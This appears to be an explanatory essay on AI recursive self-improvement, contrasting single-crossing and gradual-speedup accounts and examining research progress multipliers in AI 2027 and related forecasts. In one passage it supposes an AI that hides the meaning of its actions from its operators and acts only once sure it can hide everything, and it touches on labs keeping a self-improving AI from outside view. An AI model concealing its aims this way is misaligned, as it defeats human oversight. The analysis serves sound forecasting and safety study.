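# Measuring AI self-improvement as a research speedup instead of a single crossing

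## Self-improvement as a single crossing, and the case for a gradual rise

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. The process is called full recursive self-improvement when it needs no human work. Writers on AI have described recursive self-improvement in two ways. In the older account, it starts when an AI becomes able to build a better AI than its makers could, and from then on machines carry the work forward at machine speed. In the newer account, AI contributes a little to AI research at first and more over the years, gradually increasing the speedup, which is how much faster the research goes with AI's help than without it.

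*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in AI that comes from better methods rather than more computing power, such as a training technique that reaches the same test score with half the computation. Researchers measure gains from methods and computing power together as *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ten times the computation with methods three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute.

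A *baseline* is the period, or the imagined case without AI help, that a speedup is measured against, and "twice as fast" means little unless the baseline is known. An *alarm point* is a condition, stated in advance, that is supposed to trigger a stated response, such as stopping. Very different conditions could serve as alarm points depending on whether self-improvement is pictured as a single crossing or a gradual rise.

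### The ultraintelligent machine and the seed AI

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the crossing in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

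Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the idea into something like a design goal. In a 2007 text, quoted by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he described a *seed AI* as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Unlike Good's machine, which designs other machines, a seed AI works on itself. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that recursion happens when someone gives an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. He thought a seed AI would bring benefits only once it had some intelligence to use, and that true recursive self-improvement would come later, when it understood itself well. His account therefore also includes a period before the crossing in which the AI helps modestly.

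Good's argument moves rather quickly from being able to build something better to being able to keep doing so. J. S. Hall pointed out that even if humans could, given enough time, build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind could build another at the same level, it would not follow that either mind could improve itself without limit. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example. A factory spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. That saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The savings can fund more research, which creates a feedback loop, but each round returns less than it cost. Whether AI research is like the factory depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, which Good's argument leaves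 open.

A crossing is attractive as an alarm, though, because it is a single event that either has or hasn't happened. A company that promises to stop when an AI can build its own successor doesn't need a baseline or a way to work out how much of last year's progress was due to the AI. But if the improvement after the crossing takes days, the alarm leaves hardly any time to respond, and the people who see it may keep quiet. In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2021, in his written debate with Christiano, a lab's AI has just made itself better at rebuilding AIs. The developers get excited and give it ten times the hardware, while seriously debating whether to alert an outsider and deciding not to.

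AI companies still describe self-improvement as a single crossing. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described recursive self-improvement as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a passage in which Clark says that each new version of Claude could then come from the version before it, without human involvement. Anthropic says that this has not happened and is not inevitable.

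The same essay also describes a gradual rise, as one of three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. In the second, which the essay calls "compounding efficiency gains", AI does most of the development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, computing power or the speed of finding more efficient methods sets the pace, and people are left mostly with oversight. Anthropic thinks its own evidence points to the second.

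Because of the word "fully" in that definition, a lab where people pick the research questions and Claude does everything else has not crossed the threshold, however fast its research is going. The lab could stay below the threshold for years by keeping a few people at one step of the process, even as its research speed multiplied many times over. Anthropic also writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The definition of full self-improvement would be the natural trigger, but in the future that Anthropic considers most likely, it would never set off a pause.

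### Christiano's argument for a gradual rise

The best-known case against a sudden crossing is *Takeoff speeds*, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published on February 24, 2018. It starts from the general claim that it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. So before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have one that is a bit less intelligent.

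His argument also requires the weaker version to matter. He claims that an AI slightly less capable than an incredible one would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the later system would.

A gradual rise also requires people to have built the weaker AI and put it to use. Christiano argues that profit would motivate them. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train one that could "merely" transform it, because the investor would get six months of absurd profits. He expects people to see powerful AI coming and invest heavily, so that no large opportunity goes unused until one lab takes it.

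The gradual view of self-improvement rests on this idea applied to AI research: AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that does it very well. Christiano also thinks little will change when the last humans drop out of the process. He expects that by then they will have been improving the output only modestly, so their departure won't remove a bottleneck and make progress leap ahead.

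Christiano himself described a way the premise about use can fail. In the 2021 debate he said that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day became willing. A ban on using AI in AI research, kept for some years and then lifted, would produce the jump that his argument otherwise rules out.

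To make the claim testable, Christiano tied it to the world economy. He defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year doubling. World output grows by 3 to 4% a year, so it doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, then, the economy grows about five times as fast as usual before the first one-year doubling begins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

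Christiano was not sure of a gradual rise. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently his, raises an earlier figure of 30% to 40–50%.

### Yudkowsky's objections

On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" section by section in a chat channel, then argued with Christiano for about two hours. His sharpest counterexample came from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each fission sets off, on average, some number *k* of further fissions. If *k* is 0.999, a burst of fissions dies away, and after 10,000 rounds about a twenty-thousandth of it remains. If *k* is 1.001, the burst grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds. The builder has to raise *k* by only 0.2 per cent to get from the first result to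 the second. Yudkowsky remarked that a nearly critical pile did exist before the first critical one in Chicago, but only about an hour before. By the same reasoning, mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by only a month or an hour, and Christiano's sentence saying that it comes first would be true but useless.

Christiano replied that AI overtakes people as the main source of AI progress when it is roughly as fast at the work as they are. At that point a doubling takes something like a year, and he saw no reason for AI to overtake people only once a doubling takes ten seconds. If some system could go through runaway self-improvement in a day, he argued, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and the runaway would have happened then.

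The nuclear example shows that a smooth change in design can turn a shrinking reaction into a growing one. But the growth is dramatic in large part because a round in a pile is so short. If one round took a month, which is quick for training a new AI model, the same 22,000-fold growth at *k* = 1.001 would take more than 800 years. The underlying disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about how long one round of AI improvement takes and how far above 1 the factor gets before anybody notices. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that can access its own source code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, while Christiano was thinking of an industry.

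Yudkowsky also denied that a precursor with most of a technology has a proportional share of its impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He argued that no cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their successful plane. In his essay, Christiano attributes the chimpanzee case to the fact that evolution was not optimizing for usefulness, whereas engineers are, and the features engineers optimize tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the one case that bears directly on minds. He argued that evolution found a small change that made astronomy and biochemistry possible at once, so such changes exist regardless of what evolution was optimizing for.

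Yudkowsky also expected the decisive system to be an odd prototype outside the main investment, as the Wright Flyer was outside the main spending on vehicles. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large lab enters a field where individual programmers had been working, as DeepMind did with the board game Go, and that they become rare once an industry has spent trillions of dollars and taken the easy gains. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if AI research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a single year.

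A further objection is that an AI's behaviour can jump even when its ability rises smoothly. An AI that could conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, but expected to be caught, would do nothing. A slightly better one, certain it could conceal everything, would act. An observer watching for bad behaviour would see none until then.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the economy than it seemed. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world ended, because regulators and bureaucracies already block most of the gains that greater intelligence could bring. If a vaccine takes a day to design and years to get approved, an AI that designs it in an hour changes little. Christiano said by the end that the main thing he had learned from the conversation was that Yudkowsky did not expect sudden large revenues even where he expected a sudden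 world-ending machine. This makes world output a poor warning sign, since it could stay on trend for reasons unrelated to how capable AI is.

Christiano had meanwhile proposed a different quantity. He said that at some point there will be an AI system that makes people and AI together "2x as good at further AI progress". Yudkowsky asked whether this had to include the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole system, including its actual bottlenecks, and that his prediction would be wrong if a human gatekeeper held everything up permanently. This was an early version of the kind of speedup factor that the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* gave to each of its imagined systems.

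Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure it: "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking, for almost any task, how much computation the best method needs and how fast that amount falls, which is a measure of algorithmic progress. He said one could also hold the resources fixed and track how the quality of the results improves. For a game like Go, there are Elo ratings, the standard scores of playing strength. He conceded that the hard part may be combining many tasks into one measure that anybody cares about.

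Events since then fit Christiano's expectations fairly well on one point. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. That rise took about fifteen months, which is fast for a change described as gradual. Anthropic still does not claim to have an AI that can build its successor, so AI of middling skill at AI development did come first, and people used it. This counts only a little against Yudkowsky, who had said that he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

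### A curve without a jump can still be fast

The claim that AI progress will have no sudden jumps is often confused with the claim that it will be slow. The name "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion because it suggests slow progress, while Christiano's premises support progress without jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but one would still not want to ski down it. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later.

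Suppose, using Christiano's figures from the debate, that AI research doubles in speed after 12 months, again after another 6, then after 3, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The intervals add up to 24 months. If the speed at the start is 1, a smooth curve through these points is 24 / (24 − *t*), where *t* is the number of months since the start.

| Speed of research | Months since start | Months left |
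|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 21 | 3 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 23.98 | 0.02 (about 17 hours) |

The curve has no jump before month 24. Research speed only doubles in the first year, and it is eightfold or higher only in the last three months. No real process would follow the curve to its end, because computing power or something else would run short first. The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, and the curve flattens if improvements get harder to find. But the absence of a jump does not rule out the last three rows of the table.

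A curve like this can look like a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above the extrapolated trend, and gives its size in years of past progress. It finds no convincing argument for a large discontinuity in AI and leaves the choice of trend to judgement. Suppose someone watches the first year of the curve above, sees one doubling, and extrapolates one doubling a year. They would expect a speed of nearly 4 at month 23, but the actual speed is 24. That is about 2.7 years ahead of the first-year trend, although the curve has no break in it. Progress can also be slow and still include a jump, as in a field that stands still for ten years, improves by a fifth overnight, and then stands still again.

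Christiano's economic test also measures speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI can substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output (1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4). Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of the human level, and the total has almost doubled since then. Ordinary human growth supplies the rest of that four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of the human level (1.125 becomes 2.25). Before that, the economy had grown by little more than an eighth beyond its usual pace, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output grows exponentially in both cases, without a jump.

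### Lossy improvement and weak recursion

In a 2026 essay in Interconnects, Lambert accepts that AI models are now central to how labs build AI models, but denies that a takeoff follows. He says the classic takeoff story requires models to keep producing models, each model to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop to keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement." He thinks people looking back in a few years will see progress that was closer to linear than exponential.

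Part of the friction is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a good model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training run) is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. He also recalls that "AutoML", software for designing neural networks automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job.

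Another source of friction is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working in parallel, and some people can get value out of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone can think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. The principle behind this is Amdahl's law, from computer architecture, under which the part of a job that does not get faster limits the speedup of the whole. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies it to research staff, loosely equating automating half of the tasks with doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% with having ten times as many. Lambert's remaining source of friction is office politics. Someone has to decide which experiments get the computing power, and he does not believe companies will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems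 working alone.

Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude already does well. Lambert agrees that models will take over routine optimization and small experiments, but doubts that they will find the next paradigm. The main disagreement is therefore over how much of the frontier's progress comes from routine work, which neither side has measured. Anthropic's most striking figure illustrates Lambert's complaint, because it is a single measure from a fixed exercise with one goal, making training code run faster. The speedup Claude models achieved on it rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The evidence on research judgement is thinner. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful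 path, and an AI judge preferred its best model's next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, made a different distinction in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026, between *weak recursion* and *strong recursion*. Weak recursion is when a technology is a key input in making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball considers this the normal course of technology, and AI has been doing it for years. Strong recursion is when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as anyone knows, that has never happened. Ball adds that even people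 don't qualify, since each generation leaves more knowledge to the next but does not design better brains for its children.

Strong recursion is roughly what Anthropic calls full self-improvement and what Good earlier described as a crossing. Ball wants laws and norms to keep people in actual control of AI development. He is far less worried about weak recursion. He sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion at the leading labs and almost none for strong recursion. He counts the doubled rate of improvement that the evaluation group METR estimated for Anthropic as an example of the weak form. He would not ban weak recursion, because it also yields new medicines and materials and because every frontier company's safety plan relies on AI help.

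Ball more or less admits that the term "weak recursion" can mislead when he says there is nothing especially weak about it. He thinks it could make AI capabilities rise faster over the next year or so than they ever have, increasing the danger in cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. He therefore supports placing outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies and requiring audits and disclosure of incidents while people are still choosing what the AI systems work on.

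## What an AI research progress multiplier measures

Forecasters often measure a gradual speedup with the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a research supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, defines it exactly by comparing two hypothetical versions of the leading AI company. One uses AI to speed up its algorithmic progress, the other does not, and neither is allowed to add much computing power. If the company without AI needs *N* weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one week, the multiplier is *N*.

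At a multiplier of 3, four months of work with AI help produce as much algorithmic progress as human researchers alone would make in a year. If humans alone would triple algorithmic efficiency every year, a steady multiplier of 3 would triple it in four months and increase it 27-fold in a year.

The multiplier leaves out growth in training compute. Suppose training compute also triples every year, with or without AI help. Effective compute then grows 9-fold a year with human researchers alone (3 × 3) and 81-fold with AI help (27 × 3). At 9-fold a year, 81-fold growth takes two years. The *overall pace ratio*, which is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole improve than a stated baseline, is therefore 2 in this example, although the multiplier is 3. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise assume that about half of current progress comes from training compute.

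A multiplier is also a rate at one moment, so a company that reaches a multiplier of 3 for a week gains two extra weeks of progress. It is a poor measure of how able an AI is, because the same AI might give a high multiplier at a company whose chips are idle for lack of code, but a low one at a company without enough chips to run the code it has already finished. The multiplier can also stay at 3 while progress slows. If good ideas become harder to find, human researchers alone would slow down too, and the ratio between the two imagined companies could stay the same.

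The baseline is the company without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it use AI in what they call a static role, for example as the subject of an experiment or as a source of synthetic training data, but not to choose, write or improve experiments. They also noticed that a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, with no change in its AI, because the imagined company without AI would have fewer researchers and work more slowly. To prevent this, they give every company the same baseline, which has the staff and computing power of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, projected along past growth trends. They call this "the least bad solution" they have found. A real company measuring its own speedup would more naturally use its own staff as the baseline, and could get a different multiplier for the same AI.

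### Davidson's interval

The idea of including such a speedup in a forecast comes largely from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson built on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. In Cotra's model, better algorithms steadily lower this requirement while training runs steadily grow, and the AI arrives when a training run is large enough to meet it. The model gives a probability distribution over that single date, and AI does none of the research before then.

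Davidson instead forecasts an interval of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary.

He calculates the interval by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the fully capable AI needs. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, which is the sum of the growth rates of software quality, computation per dollar, and spending. A progress multiplier would speed up only the growth in software quality.

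In Davidson's model, covering the distance takes about 12 years if human investment rises but AI doesn't help with the work. If AI automates part of the work as it improves, the time drops to about 5 years. His forecast of 3 years is the median from running the model many times with varied inputs, and it is lower partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

In a companion post from January 2023, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives guesses that amount to early progress multipliers. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, he expects it to have automated at least 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research about 1.3 times as fast. If it has automated 40% of the research tasks, he guesses about 1.8 times. He calls the size of this effect a massive uncertainty,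 but the forecast now includes a speedup that starts small and grows before any AI can do the whole job, as Christiano had argued it would.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland start where a "superhuman coder" already exists, in March 2027, and ask how long it takes to reach superintelligence if training compute does not grow at all. They place four milestones along the way:

- A *superhuman coder* does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power.
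- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all of the research, including choosing the experiments.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the company's median researcher. The gap is twice as large, measured in doublings of the value of their work.
- An *artificial superintelligence* has a comparable lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

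They then estimate the human-only time between milestones. For the step from coder to researcher, they imagine that people have a superhuman coder but may not use it to speed up their work, and must build the superhuman researcher with a fixed supply of chips. They give a 15% chance that the coder is already a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, their median estimate is 4 years.

Calendar time is the human-only time divided by the multiplier. A superhuman coder has a multiplier of 5, so four years of human-only progress would take about ten months at that rate. But the AI improves along the way, and the multiplier is 25 by the time the superhuman researcher arrives. The code therefore interpolates exponentially between the two values, so each equal share of the work raises the multiplier by the same proportion. Halfway through the work, the multiplier is about 11.

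If the human-only time is *H* and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, the calendar time is *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*). In the table, the first two columns of figures come from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the last two come from applying this formula to the medians.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Average multiplier on the way | Calendar time to the next milestone |
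|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 10 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 64 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 594 | 1.9 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | – |

So 118 years of human-only progress fit into about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which draws the human-only times at random from wide distributions, gives a median of about a year for the whole progression. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. They also consulted professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected slower progress on the steps they considered. The forecasters' median was about half a year from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, and another year to the superintelligent researcher.

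The steps in the table get shorter because the multiplier grows faster than the human-only time. From the first step to the second, the human-only time rises nearly fivefold, while the average multiplier rises more than sixfold. If the multipliers grew more slowly than the human-only times, each step would take longer than the one before. Whether AI research behaves like the table depends on the returns to software research.

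This continuous model still depends on named milestones, because Kokotajlo and Lifland set the height of its curve by assigning multipliers to named kinds of AI. One of these, the superhuman AI researcher, can do all the research work, so its arrival is roughly the crossing that Good described. In the simulation, the multiplier rises through 25 at that point without a jump.

### Where the multipliers come from

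The 5 for a superhuman coder is the best explained of the four numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding itself goes about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up far less, since people still have to wait for experiments to run and think about the results. (This is the Amdahl's law objection, which they accept only in part, because an AI that picks better experiments can speed up progress without shortening any of the steps.)

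They then list what a company could do if writing code took almost no time. They estimate that the largest gain, a research speedup of 1.5 to 3 times, would come from concentrating computing power on the most valuable project. Today, a team that gets all of the company's chips instead of a fifth of them might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team writes code. With instant coding, it might go nearly 5 times faster. Smaller experiments and less wasted computation would each multiply the speedup by another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. They subtract a little because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5 and describe as "just a guess".

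The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this too high and turned to surveys.

One estimate of the multiplier starts from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at about 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at the frontier, who depend more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work, so progress is 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making all of them as good as the company's best multiplies it by 2.5. A loss of diversity cuts the result by about half, to a multiplier of 26.

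Another estimate starts from interviews with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. The employees estimated that AI capabilities would then improve about 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with a typical value of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into algorithmic progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because the AI researchers would all match the best human. They got 24 and settled on 25.

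The two estimates agreed better than they expected, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both use the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best rather than the median, they gave a median answer of 6.25, and 2.5 is its square root. The 250 for the superintelligent researcher relies on another answer from the survey, that better choice of experiments alone would account for a factor of 3.25. Two such jumps make a factor of about 10. The 2,000 for superintelligence adds another factor of 8, which they call a rough estimate. Every multiplier above 5 in the table therefore depends partly on the opinions of these eight people.

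The human-only times are just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 19 years for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher by assuming that it took 10 years' worth of research to automate the median researcher and 5 more to match the best one. Total research therefore grew by half. The next jump is twice as large, so total research has to grow by half twice, from 15 years' worth to about 34, an increase of 19. If matching the best researcher had taken 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60.

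Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that the multipliers are too high and the human-only times too long. These errors would partly cancel out, since halving every multiplier and every human-only time would leave the calendar times in the table unchanged. A takeoff of the predicted length would therefore be weak evidence for the multipliers. Similarly, someone at an AI company who expected a multiplier of 5 based on the table but measured 2.5 could not conclude that superintelligence was twice as far away.

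### titotal's criticism and the reply

The most detailed criticism of the modelling is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It addresses the other half of the forecast, which models when the superhuman coder arrives. That model also interpolates a multiplier exponentially, from about 1.1 at the start to its value when the superhuman coder arrives.

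titotal ran the curve backwards. By 2022 it had fallen to about 0.6. A true multiplier of 0.6 would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Read as a relative speed, it means that research had become much faster between 2022 and 2025. Yet one of the forecasters had put the effect of AI tools at only 3 to 30%. The trouble is that an exponential curve falls towards 0 as it goes back in time, whereas a progress multiplier should settle at 1, where AI makes no difference. titotal calculated that for the curve to pass through 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the superhuman coder's multiplier would have to be about 1.17.

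Another target of criticism was the curve for *time horizons*, the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. titotal also drew six curves that each arguably fit the same data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never.

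Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent their model's typical output. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a forecast has to include important factors even when there is no data on them, and that theirs was the least bad model available. They had not looked closely at titotal's section on the multiplier, but said the speedup seemed intuitively reasonable.

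The speedup had a large effect on the result, though. titotal found that removing it made the median date in the original version of Lifland's preferred model four years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo later moved closer to titotal's view. When they rebuilt the model, it forecast full automation of coding several years later than before, largely because they expected less speedup from AI in the years leading up to it. titotal's critique did not cover the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000, which have even less data behind them.

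### The AI Futures Model and its 2026 updates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released the rebuilt version, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. It covers both progress towards automated coding and the takeoff afterwards. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The median date for full coding automation was 3 to 5 years later than in the earlier model, a shift the modellers attribute more to changes in the model than to new evidence.

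They also changed how the model calculates the speedup. In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each milestone came with a multiplier, and the code filled in the values between. The new model calculates the speedup from how much of the coding AI can do, how good its *research taste* is (its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and how much computing power is available for experiments. The same formulas apply throughout, and the milestones mark stages along the curve. The new model also lets computing power grow during the takeoff, which the 2025 forecast did not.

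Very fast takeoffs became less likely as a result. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year. He raises this to 30% to account for factors the model leaves out, such as automated chip production, and puts the chance of it taking under three years at 60%. The median in the 2025 forecast was one year.

A model with so many parts is hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and treats coding and research taste as a single skill. METR therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes almost fully automated, not of the takeoff that follows. METR notes that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman research taste makes AI development far more efficient. The simpler model's date of about 2032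 is close to the larger model's dates, so the extra parameters matter mostly for what comes after automation.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, updated its forecasts again. It judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also changed the takeoff model to reflect that a company has to train an AI before benefiting from a software improvement, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Finally, it added a model with only three parameters that uses *coding uplift* to predict when the automated coder will arrive.

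Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, whereas the progress multiplier is the factor by which it speeds up algorithmic progress as a whole. With the superhuman coder, for example, coding goes about 100 times faster but research goes 5 times faster. A company that reports a large coding uplift may therefore have a small progress multiplier.

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that coding uplift minus one doubles about every five months. Subtracting one leaves only the part of the speed that comes from AI. If AI makes coding 1.5 times as fast today, that part is 0.5. It would reach 1 in five months, 2 in ten and 4 in fifteen, for uplifts of 2, 3 and 5. Going back in time, the uplift approaches 1, so the curve avoids the fault titotal found in the older interpolation. The forecast still can't give a date for the automated coder until someone decides how much uplift qualifies as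 an automated coder.

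## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would without any AI. Even if that is right, Anthropic's AI is not improving four times as fast. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and working faster does not give them more of it. Part of AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which don't grow any faster when staff work faster. And "four times as much" can refer to several kinds of output, some far less valuable than others.

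### Four meanings of "four times as productive"

Ryan Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) that outsiders could not tell what Anthropic's figure meant. He distinguished four quantities people might have in mind.

*Serial labour acceleration* is the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up, without AI, to match what they now achieve with it. The speedup covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. At a factor of 4, the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having employees who each did four hours of work per hour without burning out.

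*Parallel labour acceleration* is the factor by which the company would have to grow its staff instead, again without AI. The new people would have the same mix of skills as the current ones and know the company just as well. Greenblatt considers a given factor of parallel acceleration much less useful than the same factor of serial acceleration. If each step in a four-week line of reasoning depends on the one before, one person thinking four times as fast can finish it in a week, but four people thinking at normal speed can't.

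*Acceleration of current work* is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It can be very large, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise not have done. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably not have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the time saved overstates what the company gained.

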